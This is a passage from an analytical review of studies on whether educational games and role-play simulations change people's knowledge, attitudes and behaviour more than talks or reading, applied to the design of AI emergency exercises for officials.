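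Soekarjo and van Oostendorp then ran their own experiment with EnerCities, a computer game in which the player builds a city while balancing its economy against its environment. Knol and De Vries had earlier surveyed 653 secondary school students in five European countries and found that those who had played the game had more favourable attitudes to saving energy than those who hadn't. But the students who hadn't played were given no information in its place, so the survey couldn't show whether the difference came from playing the game or from the information in it.

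In the new experiment, 46 university students answered a first survey at home. A week later, half of them, chosen at random, played EnerCities for twenty minutes. The other half spent about the same time reading a 37-slide PowerPoint presentation with the same facts, screenshots from the game, and text in a similar style. Everyone then watched a funny four-minute video, to clear their short-term memory, and took a second survey.

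The attitude scores in this table run from 1 to 7 and the knowledge score from 0 to 15. The 95% confidence intervals are calculated from the published means and standard deviations.

| Outcome | Gain with game | Gain with slides | Game's advantage | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitudes to saving energy at home | 0.07 | 0.17 | −0.10 | −0.37 to 0.17 |
| Attitudes to public policy and the environment | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.14 | −0.14 to 0.42 |
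| Knowledge | 2.74 | 4.02 | −1.28 | −2.90 to 0.34 |

None of the differences is statistically significant. Neither group's attitudes changed significantly, possibly because the students were already keen on saving energy. Both groups learned a good deal, and the readers seem to have learned more.

With 23 people in each group, the experiment provides little evidence on whether the game changed attitudes more than the talk did. A difference would have had to be around 0.8 standard deviations for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Researchers would need about 600 people in each group to have the same chance of detecting an advantage of 0.16, the size of the French workshop's entire effect, and about 2,500 to detect an advantage half that size. The knowledge result is more informative because the interval excludes anything more than a very small advantage for the game.

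The students enjoyed the game and the slides about equally, with a slight, non-significant preference for the game. But those who read the slides found the information more credible (5.74 out of 7, against 4.83 for players) and were more likely to say they had learned a lot. Soekarjo and van Oostendorp suggest that graphics and interactive features may have distracted players from the content. An AI exercise could have a similar problem if officials remember the argument with the foreign minister but not the explanation of how the attack worked.

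However, playing a computer game alone for twenty minutes is very different from negotiating face to face for three hours. EnerCities players had nobody to persuade or defend their choices to, and they had no debriefing. If those are the parts of a role-play simulation that change people's minds, an experiment with EnerCities could not have detected their effect. Nobody appears to have run an equivalent experiment comparing a World Climate negotiation with a good three-hour lecture about C-ROADS and the bathtub analogy.

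### Simulations compared with ordinary courses

Political science teachers have come closer to running that test, because many universities teach the same subject with and without a simulation. In *Do Political Science Simulations Promote Knowledge, Engagement, Skills, and Empathy?*, Clark and Scherpereel (2023) studied a European Union (EU) simulation that brings roughly 150 American undergraduates to Washington for three days each November. Each student plays a real European leader and spends much of the autumn researching that person's career, party and opinions. In Washington, the students draft laws, argue over amendments and hold a summit.

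Clark and Scherpereel used surveys from six of the participating universities. Students answered ten true-or-false questions about the EU near the start of the semester. Those who took part in the simulation answered the questions again within two weeks of it, and the rest did so at the end of the semester.

| Group | Students | Start | End | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation and EU course | 86 | 6.29 | 7.31 | 1.02 |
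| Simulation only | 18 | 6.61 | 7.33 | 0.72 |
| EU course only | 35 | 6.11 | 7.34 | 1.23 |
| Neither | 11 | 4.82 | 6.45 | 1.63 |

Taken together, the simulation participants gained almost a full point (*p* = 0.001), but students who only took a course gained slightly more. A before-and-after study of the simulation participants alone would have made the simulation look effective. Clark and Scherpereel had predicted that the simulation would increase knowledge no more than lectures would, partly because an earlier comparison by Krain and Lantis had found roughly equal gains.

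The eleven students in the bottom row, who took neither the course nor the simulation, improved the most. They started at about the score that guessing would give, so they had plenty of room to rise, and eleven people are too few to establish anything. Still, their improvement makes it harder to credit the simulation with a gain of one point.

Students also chose whether to take part, which makes every comparison between the groups less reliable. Students who sign up for three days of simulated EU negotiations probably differ from those who don't, and a survey at the start of the semester measures only some of the differences.

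The other outcomes were mostly flat. Participants' interest in the EU slipped from 3.19 to 3.13, well within chance. It rose when Clark and Scherpereel left out 2018, when something apparently went wrong, but a result that depends on dropping the worst year is weak evidence. Participants did report discussing international politics a little more often with friends and family (*p* = 0.08), while students who only took the course didn't. Participants' ratings of their own public speaking, leadership and negotiation skills didn't change significantly, and students who only took a course raised their negotiation ratings by more. Perhaps three days of bargaining made some participants more aware of the skills they still lacked.

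The most interesting result for an AI exercise is that students who played supporters of the EU tended to become more supportive of it, while those who played its critics tended to become more critical (*p* < 0.01). On a scale from 0 (most supportive) to 10 (most opposed), the average barely moved, from 4.9 to 4.81, but the typical student moved by about 1.5 points in one direction or the other. Students' positions on the left-right scale showed no such drift. Clark and Scherpereel attribute this difference to American students having firm views about left and right but having hardly thought about European integration.

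Each student rated the leader's position in the same survey in which they gave their own second answer. A student who misread the scale, or used it in an unusual way, would have shifted both ratings together and produced some of the correlation. The individual movement also includes the normal variation in anyone's answers from one survey to the next. But if the drift is real, it shows that an average can hide changes in individual beliefs. Many officials have only recently started thinking about AI emergencies. If half of them play a safety regulator and half play a company executive, the exercise might change a lot of beliefs without changing the average.

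Two studies of Statecraft, an online simulation of international relations that more than 190 colleges have used, add to the doubts. Eric Cox, a political scientist at Texas Christian University, taught two sections of an introductory course in the same semester, with the same lecture notes, slides and exams. One section played Statecraft and the other wrote a research paper. Students' grades before the course were the best predictor of their exam results. The class time spent on Statecraft may have lowered scores on at least one exam, and Cox adjusted the simulation section's marks on that exam for fairness. The students still enjoyed Statecraft and generally thought it was better than writing a paper, even though it was more work. Organisers of AI exercises often collect satisfaction forms, and Cox's findings are a good reason not to treat them as evidence of learning.

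Nilay Saiya, also a political scientist, studied attitudes instead of exam results. Playing Statecraft didn't generally change undergraduates' foreign policy preferences. Students who started out very hawkish or very dovish did become more moderate, but regression to the mean would produce the same change. Saiya also examined students who hadn't played and found no sign that their individual characteristics had made them more hawkish or dovish by the end of the semester. That doesn't show whether the game moderated the extreme students' views, which would require a comparison with equally extreme students who didn't play.

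Most of these classroom studies found that students who played a simulation learned about as much as other students, so a teacher might reasonably prefer the simulation because it is livelier. But simulations take longer, which matters more for busy officials. Nothing in these studies suggests that officials need to play a game to learn who has the legal power to close the payment system.

### What the large reviews compare

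Pooling many studies gets round the problem of small samples, but it helps show whether a game works better than a talk only if the control groups were given a talk. The review *How to Evaluate Games in Education* (2024) covered 43 evaluations. In 22 of them, the reviewers couldn't tell what teaching material the control group had used. Some evaluations described the teaching only as "standard" or "traditional", which could mean anything from an excellent lesson to a photocopied worksheet. Ten of the 43 reported worse results with the game.

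The largest body of evidence on attitudes concerns video games that tell a story. In *Video Games and Attitude Change*, Kolek, Ropovik and colleagues (2023) combined 101 estimates of the effect on explicit attitudes, which people state when asked, and found an average of *g* = 0.24. The average was *g* = 0.36 across 18 estimates for implicit attitudes, the automatic associations that psychologists infer from measures such as reaction times.

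The result for implicit attitudes is somewhat reassuring about demand effects. Reaction times are harder to fake than opinions, so if players were only telling researchers what they wanted to hear, the implicit effect should be the smaller one. Kolek and colleagues also found very little publication bias, which arises when studies with disappointing results go unpublished. But they judged half of the studies to be at high risk of bias for other reasons, such as the way researchers ran them, and averaging the results doesn't remove that bias. The figure of 0.24 measures what a game adds to a talk only to the extent that the comparison groups had the same information as the players.

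*Effectiveness of Digital Serious Games on Knowledge and Attitudes in Public Health* (2026), a review of 40 randomised trials with 8,764 participants, reports that health games improved attitudes by 0.50 standard deviations "compared with traditional education". But according to the review's own list of trials, only five of the 16 behind that figure compared the game with another form of teaching. Nine compared it with no intervention and two with patients' usual care, so an organiser can't rely on the figure to judge whether a game would work better than a talk.

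The largest of those five trials involved 374 adults in Singapore, who either played a game about vaccination or used a website with no game. Attitudes improved in both groups, with no significant difference between them. The other four trials, which had 319 participants in total, mostly favoured the game. So the evidence that health games improve attitudes more than other teaching does comes mainly from small trials, and the largest trial doesn't support it.

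The review's figure for attitudes also calls for caution because it combines beliefs, perceptions and intentions, which can change separately. Games played in a single session, as an AI exercise would be, had an average effect of 0.30, compared with 0.53 for games spread over several sessions. Results varied so much that the reviewers estimate the effect of a new game could fall anywhere between −0.42 and 1.43, which implies roughly a one in eight chance that the game would leave attitudes worse than the comparison group's.

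Small trials may also have inflated the average. The reviewers tested whether smaller trials reported bigger effects, a common sign that small trials with weak results went unpublished. For attitudes, the test gave *p* = 0.05. The reviewers concluded that this showed no sign of the problem, but it did by their own threshold of 0.10.

One trial in the same review shows why a comparison group is useful even when it receives no intervention. Dutch children played a game about infectious diseases, read a leaflet or did neither. Knowledge improved in all three groups, with no significant difference between them.

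### Why the effect sizes can't be subtracted

Subtracting one of the two best-known climate results from the other isn't sound. Urgency rose by 0.38 after World Climate in a study with no control group, and 2tonnes raised policy support by 0.16 in a randomised trial. The difference of 0.22 is not a measure of how much of World Climate's gain came from something other than the game, nor is it evidence that negotiating in a role works better than playing as yourself.

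The studies measured different outcomes. Supporting the beef tax means agreeing to pay twice as much for a burger, while feeling more worried involves no expense. The players also came from different countries and played different games, and the World Climate figure leaves out more than half of the participants.

The way researchers build a score also affects the result. World Climate's urgency score is an average of six answers, and averages vary less from person to person than single answers do. If each answer has a standard deviation of 1 and any two answers correlate at 0.4, the standard deviation of the average is

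$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + 5 \times 0.4}{6}} \approx 0.71$$

An exercise that moved all six answers by 0.16 standard deviations would therefore move their average by 0.16 / 0.71, or about 0.23 standard deviations. The effect size is over 40% larger, even though participants' opinions changed by the same amount.

Comparisons between other studies are inconsistent. In *A Meta-analysis of Learning Outcomes in Serious Games*, Florea, Pintea and colleagues (2026) pooled nine before-and-after studies and found an average gain in knowledge of 0.64. The health review, which used only randomised trials, found 0.66. Subtracting one from the other would imply that going without a control group makes no difference to estimates of learning, but the results from the Dutch children and the eleven students who never studied the EU suggest that it does. To find out how much of World Climate's 0.38 the game causes,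 researchers would have to run World Climate and randomise when participants are surveyed, as Bradley and colleagues did with 2tonnes. To find out whether the game is worth three hours, they would also have to give some groups a three-hour talk.

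## How playing a role might persuade

The French trial shows that three hours of teaching and play can change opinions, but not which part of the session changed them. The best design for an exercise depends on the answer. If players change their minds because they learn facts, an organiser could keep the briefing and drop the game. If they change their minds because the experience affects their feelings, she needs the drama. If people come to believe whatever they argue for, her most important decision may be who plays which part. If players start to support a measure because they have seen it work, she should focus on the feedback.

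### Learning the facts

Researchers who study risk communication call one version of the factual explanation the *information deficit model*. According to this model, people fail to act on a danger because they know too little about it, so better information will lead them to act. If it is right, the players who learn most from a simulation should change most, and a talk with the same facts should work about as well as the simulation.

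Rooney-Varga and colleagues checked whether the players who learned the most also changed the most. They used regression, which estimates how closely a gain in one score goes with a gain in another, holding the other scores constant.

| Gain in | Link with intention to act | Link with desire to learn more |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Hope | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Knowledge | Not significant | Not significant |

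Players whose sense of urgency rose by one standard deviation more than others' tended to increase their intention to act by 0.34 standard deviations more. Players who learned more about the climate showed no significant extra gain in intention.

Rooney-Varga and colleagues take this as evidence against the information deficit model. It does count against the idea that facts are enough, but the study could easily have missed an association with knowledge gains. Two of the three knowledge scores, on human causes and the bathtub problem, were marked only right or wrong, so a lucky guess counted as a gain. The third, on the impacts of climate change, started close to its maximum. Crude measures like these make real associations look weaker. The strict significance threshold also meant that a coefficient below roughly 0.1 wouldn't have counted as significant.

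Learning facts could also affect intention indirectly, by increasing urgency. Participants who gained more knowledge of impacts also tended to gain more urgency (0.28), and those who gained more urgency tended to gain more intention (0.34). If both links were causal, learning one standard deviation more about impacts would raise intention through urgency by 0.28 × 0.34, or about 0.1 standard deviations.

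The EnerCities experiment is better evidence against a purely factual explanation. Students learned a good deal, but their attitudes, which were already favourable, didn't change significantly. Still, some facts bear on a decision more than others. Someone could learn exactly how carbon dioxide accumulates without learning anything about whether a beef tax would help.

### Feeling more urgency or hope

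Rooney-Varga and colleagues prefer an emotional explanation, in which World Climate makes players more worried and more hopeful, and those feelings make them want to act. They suggest that fear motivates players, instead of making them defensive, because nobody lectures them and they see the consequences of their own pledges.

Even if the links in the table were entirely causal, feelings would explain only part of the gain in intention. The share follows from the coefficients and the published *t* statistics for the average gains in urgency (13.85), hope (6.24) and intention (10.41):

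$$\frac{0.34 \times 13.85 + 0.19 \times 6.24}{10.41} \approx 0.57$$

So the average rise in urgency and hope would account for about 57% of the average rise in intention.

There are good reasons to doubt that the links are entirely causal. Players reported their feelings and intentions on the same form, minutes apart, so anything that raised both answers, such as enjoying the afternoon or wanting to be kind to the facilitator, would make the gains correlate. If a shared influence accounted for a third of the variation in each gain, the two gains would correlate at 0.33 even if neither affected the other. It would also produce the contrast with knowledge, because a good mood can't improve what players know.

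Deciding to act could also increase a player's sense of urgency. A player who decides during the debriefing to write to her senator may then say that climate change matters more to her personally, which is one of the six questions in the urgency score. Regression can't determine the direction of influence, because any two gains that correlate will predict each other, whichever one is the cause. The same limitation applies to the feedback that Rooney-Varga and colleagues describe between urgency and knowledge of impacts, which they infer because each predicted the other, with coefficients of 0.28 and 0.26.

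Participants who arrived feeling more urgency also gained more in intention (0.30), after allowing for their initial intention. Regression to the mean could produce this too, because someone who is very worried but scores low on intention probably gave an unusually low answer that day.

To show that feelings cause intentions, researchers have to change participants' feelings while keeping the facts the same. Psychologists attempted something closer to this when they had smokers act out a cancer diagnosis. The French trial does show that a workshop can change feelings. Bradley and colleagues let students pick up to two emotions that climate change aroused in them, and the share who picked a positive one, such as hope or motivation, was 8 percentage points higher after the session. They didn't test whether those emotions led to support for the policies.

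### Believing what you argue

In 1954 the psychologists Irving Janis and Bert King reported an experiment in which people had to improvise a speech for a view they disagreed with. *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (Festinger and Carlsmith, 1959) summarises the results of this experiment and a 1956 follow-up. The speakers' private opinions moved towards the view they had argued for, and further than those of people who only listened or who read out a prepared text. Janis and King thought that the speakers had convinced themselves by rehearsing the case and thinking up new arguments for it, a process psychologists call self-persuasion.

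Festinger and Carlsmith thought the evidence for that explanation was inconclusive, and offered another. In their theory of cognitive dissonance, saying something you don't believe causes discomfort, and you can relieve that by starting to believe it. They had Stanford students spend an hour on dull tasks, such as turning pegs, and then paid some of them to tell the next student that it had been fun. In what looked like an unrelated interview, students rated their enjoyment of the tasks from −5 to +5. The average was −0.45 for those who had told no lie, +1.35 for those paid one dollar, and −0.05 for those paid twenty dollars. According to the theory, the students paid twenty dollars had a good excuse for lying and so felt little discomfort. Each group had only 20 students, after the researchers excluded 11 others, all from the two paid groups.

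The disagreement matters for role-play because participants can attribute what they say to their assigned role. If an official playing the central bank governor blames a foreign state because her role sheet tells her to, she has no reason to feel uncomfortable, so dissonance theory predicts that the role won't change her beliefs. But her beliefs should change, even though the role was assigned, if people are persuaded by the arguments they invent.

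A much larger experiment supports the second prediction. In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) recruited 4,898 people across 39 laboratories. Two groups of students spent up to five minutes writing arguments for an unpopular university policy, usually higher tuition fees. The researchers reminded one group that they were free to refuse and simply told the other to begin. A third group instead suggested other policies for the university to look into.

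Arguing for the policy made students slightly more favourable to it than the third group (*d* = 0.26), and being free to refuse made no difference. Students who wrote against their own view felt more conflicted, but those who felt most conflicted ended up less favourable to the policy, which doesn't fit well with the idea that discomfort causes the change. Vaidis and colleagues don't rule out dissonance, because contradicting yourself might be enough to cause it even without a free choice, but they accept that self-persuasion could also explain the result.

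The experiment also shows that the change can be small. Among students who had answered a survey beforehand, support rose by about one point in the groups that argued for the policy, but it also rose by about half a point in the third group. Most students still opposed higher fees after arguing for them.

Competitive debating is closer to a role-play simulation, because people argue aloud, against opponents, for a side they didn't choose. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed 473 debaters at four international competitions that assigned sides at random. After 15 minutes of preparation, the debaters estimated the probability that factual statements were true, with a cash prize for accuracy. Each statement helped one side's case. Debaters rated statements that helped their own side about 7 percentage points more likely to be true than their opponents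 did. After an hour of hearing the other side's arguments, the gap was still about 5 points, and most of it remained the next day.

Demand effects are an unlikely explanation. Everyone knew sides were assigned at random, only 19% of debaters guessed roughly what the researchers were looking for, and excluding those debaters didn't shrink the effect. Raising the prize from 5 to 50 euros made no clear difference to factual beliefs either.

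Schwardmann and colleagues also describe where self-persuasion is weak:

- Before the debate, sides had no significant effect on how debaters divided money between charities, and the effect afterwards was small.
- Debaters with more than the median experience showed less than half as much bias in their factual beliefs as the others, but just as much confidence that their side had the better case.
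- The effect varied widely by topic. It was over three times the average for a motion on hiring private military companies to fight terrorism, and absent for some others.
- The overall effect was about a fifth of the average in earlier laboratory studies.

Janis and King's explanation only partly fits the debating results. Debaters did think of more arguments for their own side, but the researchers estimated that this imbalance accounted for only 14% of the effect on factual beliefs and 44% of the effect on confidence.

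### The part a player gets

If people move towards the views they argue for, the roles they are assigned will affect the results. An official who plays a minister sceptical of AI risk has to think of reasons why the warnings are exaggerated, and may come to believe some of them. Another who plays a safety regulator has to argue that the warnings are justified, and could shift the other way. This would fit the results of the simulated EU negotiations, in which American students tended to move towards the position of the leader they played.

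Assigning more players to one side can also shift the group's average. Suppose the debaters' 7-point gap applied to an AI exercise with twenty players, with each side moving 3.5 points toward its assigned view. If the organisers cast fifteen players as worried and five as sceptical, the casting alone would raise the average risk estimate by (15 − 5) × 3.5 / 20, or 1.75 points.

World Climate could have a similar effect, since a delegate for India spends the session arguing that rich countries should pay. But Rooney-Varga and colleagues don't list a player's bloc among the personal characteristics in their regressions, which include age and education. The drift may also be weaker in a negotiation than in a debate. Schwardmann and colleagues warn that debating is extremely competitive and that their results might not hold where people are trying to reach agreement. Most AI crisis exercises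 combine competition and negotiation, because ministers must agree on a response while defending their own departments.

The timing of role assignment may also matter. In a 1995 mock-trial experiment that Schwardmann and colleagues review, pairs of opponents disagreed much more about a fair settlement if they learned their sides before reading the case than if they learned them afterwards. A later replication found an effect about half as large. So an organiser who wants participants to weigh the technical briefing fairly should assign roles after it.

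Roles can also change how players feel about other people, and empathy with opponents reportedly increased in some town role-plays. This effect is separate from self-persuasion, and either could occur without the other.

### Seeing a measure work

Students in the 2tonnes workshop see how far their chosen policies cut emissions, which might convince them that a beef tax would work and so lead them to support it. Bradley and colleagues planned to test this explanation against the possibility that the workshop reduces *psychological distance*, the sense that climate change is remote from one's own life.

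They used mediation analysis, which splits an effect into a part that passes through some intermediate change and a part that doesn't. In its simplest form,

$$\text{total effect} = a \times b + c$$

where *a* is how much the workshop changes belief in the policy's effectiveness, *b* is how much that belief changes support, and *c* is everything else the workshop does to support. The results below are in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

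| Part of the effect on support | Beef tax | Flight ban |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 5.2 (2.5 to 8.4) | 5.4 (2.5 to 8.6) |
| Through belief that the policy works | 6.7 (5.1 to 8.4) | 5.2 (3.3 to 7.2) |
| Everything except that belief | −1.5 (−4.0 to 1.2) | 0.2 (−2.3 to 2.8) |
| Through psychological distance | 0.2 (−0.5 to 0.9) | 0.1 (−0.4 to 0.7) |

Belief in effectiveness accounted for essentially all of the effect, and psychological distance for almost none. For the beef tax, the part due to belief is larger than the total effect because the estimate for everything else is slightly negative, though the true value could easily be zero.

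This is the most direct evidence from a climate simulation for any of the explanations, but randomisation supports only part of it. Students were randomly chosen to answer after the workshop, so *a* and the total effect are sound. Belief in the beef tax wasn't randomised, so treating *b* as causal means assuming that nothing else affects both belief and support, and that support doesn't affect belief.

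Both assumptions are doubtful. People who like a policy for other reasons tend to say that it works. Students who wanted to please the facilitator could have both called the tax effective and supported it. The workshop might also have made students more optimistic in general, which could raise both answers. Suppose the workshop raised belief in effectiveness by 10 points and *b* appeared to be 0.6, giving an indirect effect of 6 points. If half of the 0.6 came from students who already liked the tax and so called it effective, the true indirect effect would be 3 points. Bradley and colleagues ran sensitivity analyses, which estimate how strong a hidden influence would have to be to overturn the result, but these can't rule out such an influence.

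The comparison with psychological distance also favours effectiveness. Asking whether a beef tax works is very similar to asking whether you support one, while asking how remote climate change feels is more general. Answers to the two tax questions would probably correlate more strongly even if neither perceived effectiveness nor psychological distance caused any support.

World Climate may work partly by strengthening a related belief, that people acting together can solve the problem. In slides on their later sessions, Rooney-Varga and colleagues list "simulated collective efficacy" among the features that might explain the game's effects, and most of the students interviewed after the game said they had more confidence in collective action. But believing that governments could agree is different from believing that a particular policy would cut emissions, so researchers should measure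 the two beliefs separately.

If this explanation is right, players in an AI exercise may come to support whichever measure the control team decides will succeed, even if it would not work in a real emergency.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

The explanations are mostly compatible. Learning that a measure works is a form of information, and it may also give people hope. Players who argue for the measure will also remember more of the facts in its favour. Different explanations may also account for different outcomes, with feelings affecting what people intend to do and beliefs about effectiveness affecting which policies they support. Only the stronger claims conflict, such as the claim that facts alone are enough.

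To find out how much each suspected cause contributes, researchers would have to vary the causes experimentally, instead of measuring them afterwards and looking for correlations.

| Explanation | What to vary by lottery | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Information | A game or a talk with the same facts | Similar changes in both groups |
| Feeling | A vivid or a plain account of the same harm | Stronger intentions after the vivid account |
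| Self-persuasion | Which side each player argues | Players drift towards their own side |
| Perceived efficacy | Whether players see a successful measure's results before the survey | More support among those who see them |

An organiser could test two of these at once. In the payments exercise, she could randomly assign participants within each session to argue for or against the shutdown power. She could also tell participants in a random half of the sessions that the shutdown worked before they fill in the survey, and tell the others just afterwards. Delaying the result is better than inventing a false one because it doesn't misinform anyone.

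The main obstacle is the number of players needed. Arguing a side produced a gap of 0.26 standard deviations in the debaters' factual beliefs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap that size, she would need about 230 people on each side, or 23 sessions of twenty officials. If she also surveyed everyone beforehand, she would need about 13 sessions, assuming answers before and after correlated at 0.67, as they did for urgency in World Climate. Testing the effect of seeing the result would take more sessions, because players in the same room hear the same discussion and influence one another's answers.

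## How long the change lasts and whether people act on it

The World Climate surveys don't show whether players' changes of mind last, because Rooney-Varga and colleagues questioned people just after they had played. Researchers surveyed some students in the French 2tonnes trial again after six weeks, and older experiments with smokers and with educational games also included later follow-ups.

### What might last

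A lasting effect could take several forms. An official who raises her estimate of the risk of an AI emergency from 10% to 25% during the payments exercise may still answer 25% a month later, even though she hasn't thought about the subject since. A colleague whose estimate never moved may remember the exercise whenever he reads about a bank outage. Another participant may have forgotten most of the afternoon, but the review of her ministry's plan that she asked for the next morning is now under way.

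An organiser can check whether a change in belief has lasted by repeating her original question. It is harder to check whether people still think about the subject, because an email headed "AI exercise: follow-up survey" reminds them of it. She could instead ask which risks worry them most before she mentions AI. She may not need a survey to track actions, since a request for a review leaves a record.

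In the French trial, students who had just finished the workshop were more favourable to climate policies, but they ranked climate change no higher among political issues. If they did not give it higher priority right after the workshop, there is little reason to expect them to do so weeks later.

### The French students six weeks later

Bradley and colleagues invited all 1,845 students to take a second survey six weeks after the workshop, and 330 (18%) did. Those who replied were slightly older than the rest and came from less wealthy families. They were also more left-wing, flew less, ate less red meat and had been more favourable to the three policies from the start.

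The table shows two estimates of how much higher support was after six weeks, in percentage points. The first follows students who had answered the original survey just before their workshop. The second compares the trial's two groups. The 95% intervals are calculated from the published *p* values. Those for the beef tax are the widest consistent with *p* < 0.001, because Bradley and colleagues don't give an exact value.

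| Policy | Same-day effect | Same students, six weeks later | Between groups, six weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beef tax | 7 | 22 (9 to 35) | 20 (8 to 32) |
| Meat-free canteen | 7 | 13 (5 to 21) | 19 (6 to 32) |
| Flight ban | 7 | 4 (−8 to 16) | 3 (−7 to 13) |

Bradley and colleagues conclude that the effect on the first two policies seems to last. They think support for the flight ban had less room to rise because it started highest, at 55%, but it rose as much as the others on the day of the workshop. The intervals for the flight ban include both zero and the original seven-point rise, so the effect may have disappeared or may not have faded at all.

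The beef tax result is hard to believe. Most attempts at persuasion weaken with time, but this effect would have had to triple after the students went back to their ordinary courses. The workshop could have started arguments among friends that went on for weeks, but a simpler explanation is that students who found it convincing were more likely to answer another survey about it than students who were bored.

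The original and later effects are consistent on that basis. If the workshop had raised support by 22 points among the 18% who later replied and by less than 4 points among everyone else, the average increase on the day would still have been 7 points. The same-day results suggest that its effects did vary in this direction, because it seemed to affect right-leaning students less than others and former activists more.

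### What each estimate can identify

Every group in the trial had taken the workshop by the sixth week. The students who took the first survey before playing were a control group for only three hours, which limits what any analysis of the second survey can show.

Let *μ* be average support before the workshop, *e*₀ the workshop's effect on the day and *e*₆ the effect that remains after six weeks. Let *δ* be any change over those six weeks that has nothing to do with the workshop. If the students who replied were typical of everyone, average support in each survey would be:

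| Group | Day of the workshop | Six weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Surveyed before playing | *μ* | *μ* + *e*₆ + *δ* |
| Surveyed after playing | *μ* + *e*₀ | *μ* + *e*₆ + *δ* |

The first estimate uses only the top row. It compares each student with herself, so the respondents' left-wing politics don't inflate it directly. But as a before-and-after comparison, it measures *e*₆ + *δ*. Familiarity with the questions and demand effects could also have shifted the second set of answers.

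Bradley and colleagues describe the second estimate as a difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in one group from the change in the other. With the equation they print, the result should be

$$\left[(\mu + e_6 + \delta) - (\mu + e_0)\right] - \left[(\mu + e_6 + \delta) - \mu\right] = -e_0$$

The remaining effect cancels out, so the equation should produce about −7 whether the workshop changed students permanently or for only a few hours. The published estimate for the beef tax is +20, so it probably wasn't calculated with the printed equation. Perhaps Bradley and colleagues compared the bottom row's answers after six weeks with the top row's answers before the workshop. That would be sensible, but it would again measure *e*₆ + *δ*. If the comparison included students who never answered the second survey, the estimate would also be too high, because those who did answer had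 started out more favourable.

The results for emotions suggest that something did inflate the second estimate. In that estimate, the share of students who picked a positive emotion about climate change was 15 percentage points higher after six weeks (*p* = 0.01). In the first estimate, which follows the same students, the share was one point lower (*p* = 0.86). Bradley and colleagues say that the effect on positive emotions persists, but only the second estimate supports that.

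Knowledge held up better, with gains of 14 points by the first method and 33 by the second. However, the original survey asked two questions about carbon footprints, and the second survey repeated only one of them. If that question was the easier one, these figures overstate the gain.

Separating *e*₆ from *δ* would have required a group of students who had still not taken the workshop by the sixth week. That was impossible in this trial, but organisers who run several sessions can often create such a group with a waiting list.

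### The missing 82%

A worst-case bound shows how much depends on the students who didn't reply. Suppose those who did reply started with 34% support for the beef tax, the average in the control group, and rose by 22 points to 56%. If *m* is the percentage of the missing students who supported the tax after six weeks, support among all the students was

$$0.18 \times 56 + 0.82 \times m$$

Since *m* could be anything from 0 to 100, support could be anywhere from 10% to 92%, a change of −24 to +58 points from the original 34%. The respondents started somewhat above 34%, but each ten points above that would raise both limits by less than two points. The range is 82 points wide because 82% of the students are missing, and only assumptions about those students can narrow it.

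A reasonable pessimistic assumption is that the missing students went back to their original opinions. The average lasting effect would then be 0.18 × 22, or about 4 points, for the beef tax and 2 or 3 points for the canteen. For the average effect on the beef tax to be zero, the missing students would have to have ended up about 5 points less favourable than they began. The follow-up is therefore some evidence that the effect lasted, provided nothing else changed students' minds in those weeks. But the lasting effect on support for the beef tax across all the students is probably much closer to 4 points than to 22.

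Researchers who ran clinics for smokers had the same problem in the 1960s. Schwartz's *A Critical Review and Evaluation of Smoking Control Methods* (1969) describes a Stockholm clinic that treated 1,012 volunteers. Its director reported that up to 61% were successful at follow-up, but he had counted only some of those who completed the treatment. A Norwegian group that followed up the same study found that 23% had succeeded.

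Schwartz therefore checked whether each study had followed up at least three-quarters of its participants, and only 20 of the 62 on his list had. The French follow-up reached 18% of its participants, which would fall far short of that standard.

### Smokers who acted out a diagnosis

In 1965, the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann tried a much more frightening kind of role-play, known as emotional role-playing. They asked smokers to act out a visit to a doctor who tells them they have cancer. The experimenter played the doctor from a script, and the smoker improvised the patient's part as though the news were real.

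According to Schwartz, the role-players cut their smoking by 10.5 cigarettes a day, while a control group that listened to a taped message cut theirs by 4.8, a statistically significant difference. Few role-play experiments have a comparison group that received information instead of nothing. This one suggests that listening alone would have achieved nearly half of the role-players' reduction. The additional reduction of 5.7 cigarettes a day is the best evidence in this literature that acting a part can change what people do. Mann and Janis reported in 1968 that the role-players' reduction was still larger than the listeners' after 18 months.

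Schwartz nevertheless left the experiment out of his main list because Janis and Mann hadn't reported how many people quit completely. That number matters because, in research he cites, half of the smokers who had only cut down relapsed within three months, compared with 9% of those who had stopped. An average fall of 10.5 cigarettes could come from a few people quitting or from many cutting down for a while, and the results a few years later would probably be very different.

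A small Japanese experiment found a similar pattern over a shorter period. In *The Effect of Empathic Contact in Emotional Role-Playing*, Takahasi (1977) recruited 30 women students who smoked. Some played the patient, while the control group watched on video and received only the information. The role-players changed their attitudes and their smoking more, and kept more of the change. The women who watched changed little, and after ten days the change was in the wrong direction. Takahasi also found that anxiety, not fear, accounted for the effect, but 30 volunteers are too few to reliably separate two such similar feelings.

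A study by Guilford, also in Schwartz's review, shows the risk of ending follow-up too early. After three months, 34% of treated smokers had succeeded, against 23% of the controls, but after a year the figure was 16% in both groups. The treatment would have looked effective if follow-up had ended at three months. It would also have looked effective after a year if there had been no control group, because the organisers could have claimed credit for the 16%.

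Smoking is also an unusually favourable test for role-play. The smoker plays herself as the patient, and she can change a behaviour she repeats many times a day without anyone's permission. An official who leaves an AI exercise wanting better plans for a payments failure must first persuade colleagues and find a budget, so the exercise might lead to much less action even if the fright lasts just as long.

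### Delayed tests and fading opinions

Educational games have more follow-up studies, though these mostly measure learning. Wouters, van Nimwegen and colleagues (2013), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Cognitive and Motivational Effects of Serious Games*, compared computer games with lectures, reading, exercises and other conventional teaching of the same material. Players scored 0.29 standard deviations higher on tests. On delayed tests, the advantage was 0.36, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.07 to 0.65. Most delays were between one and five weeks, and the longest was 27 weeks.

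The advantage didn't necessarily grow, since the two figures come from largely different studies. The first combines 77 comparisons and the second only 17. Comparisons that tested learners both times are a better check. In at least ten of the 17, the game's advantage changed by less than 0.15 standard deviations between the two tests. That is fairly good evidence that learning from a game lasts about as well as learning from a lesson, at least for a few weeks. People may still forget much of what they learned. If players' scores fell from 80 to 60 while the other group's fell from 75 to 55, both groups would have forgotten a lot, but the game's advantage would still be 5 points.

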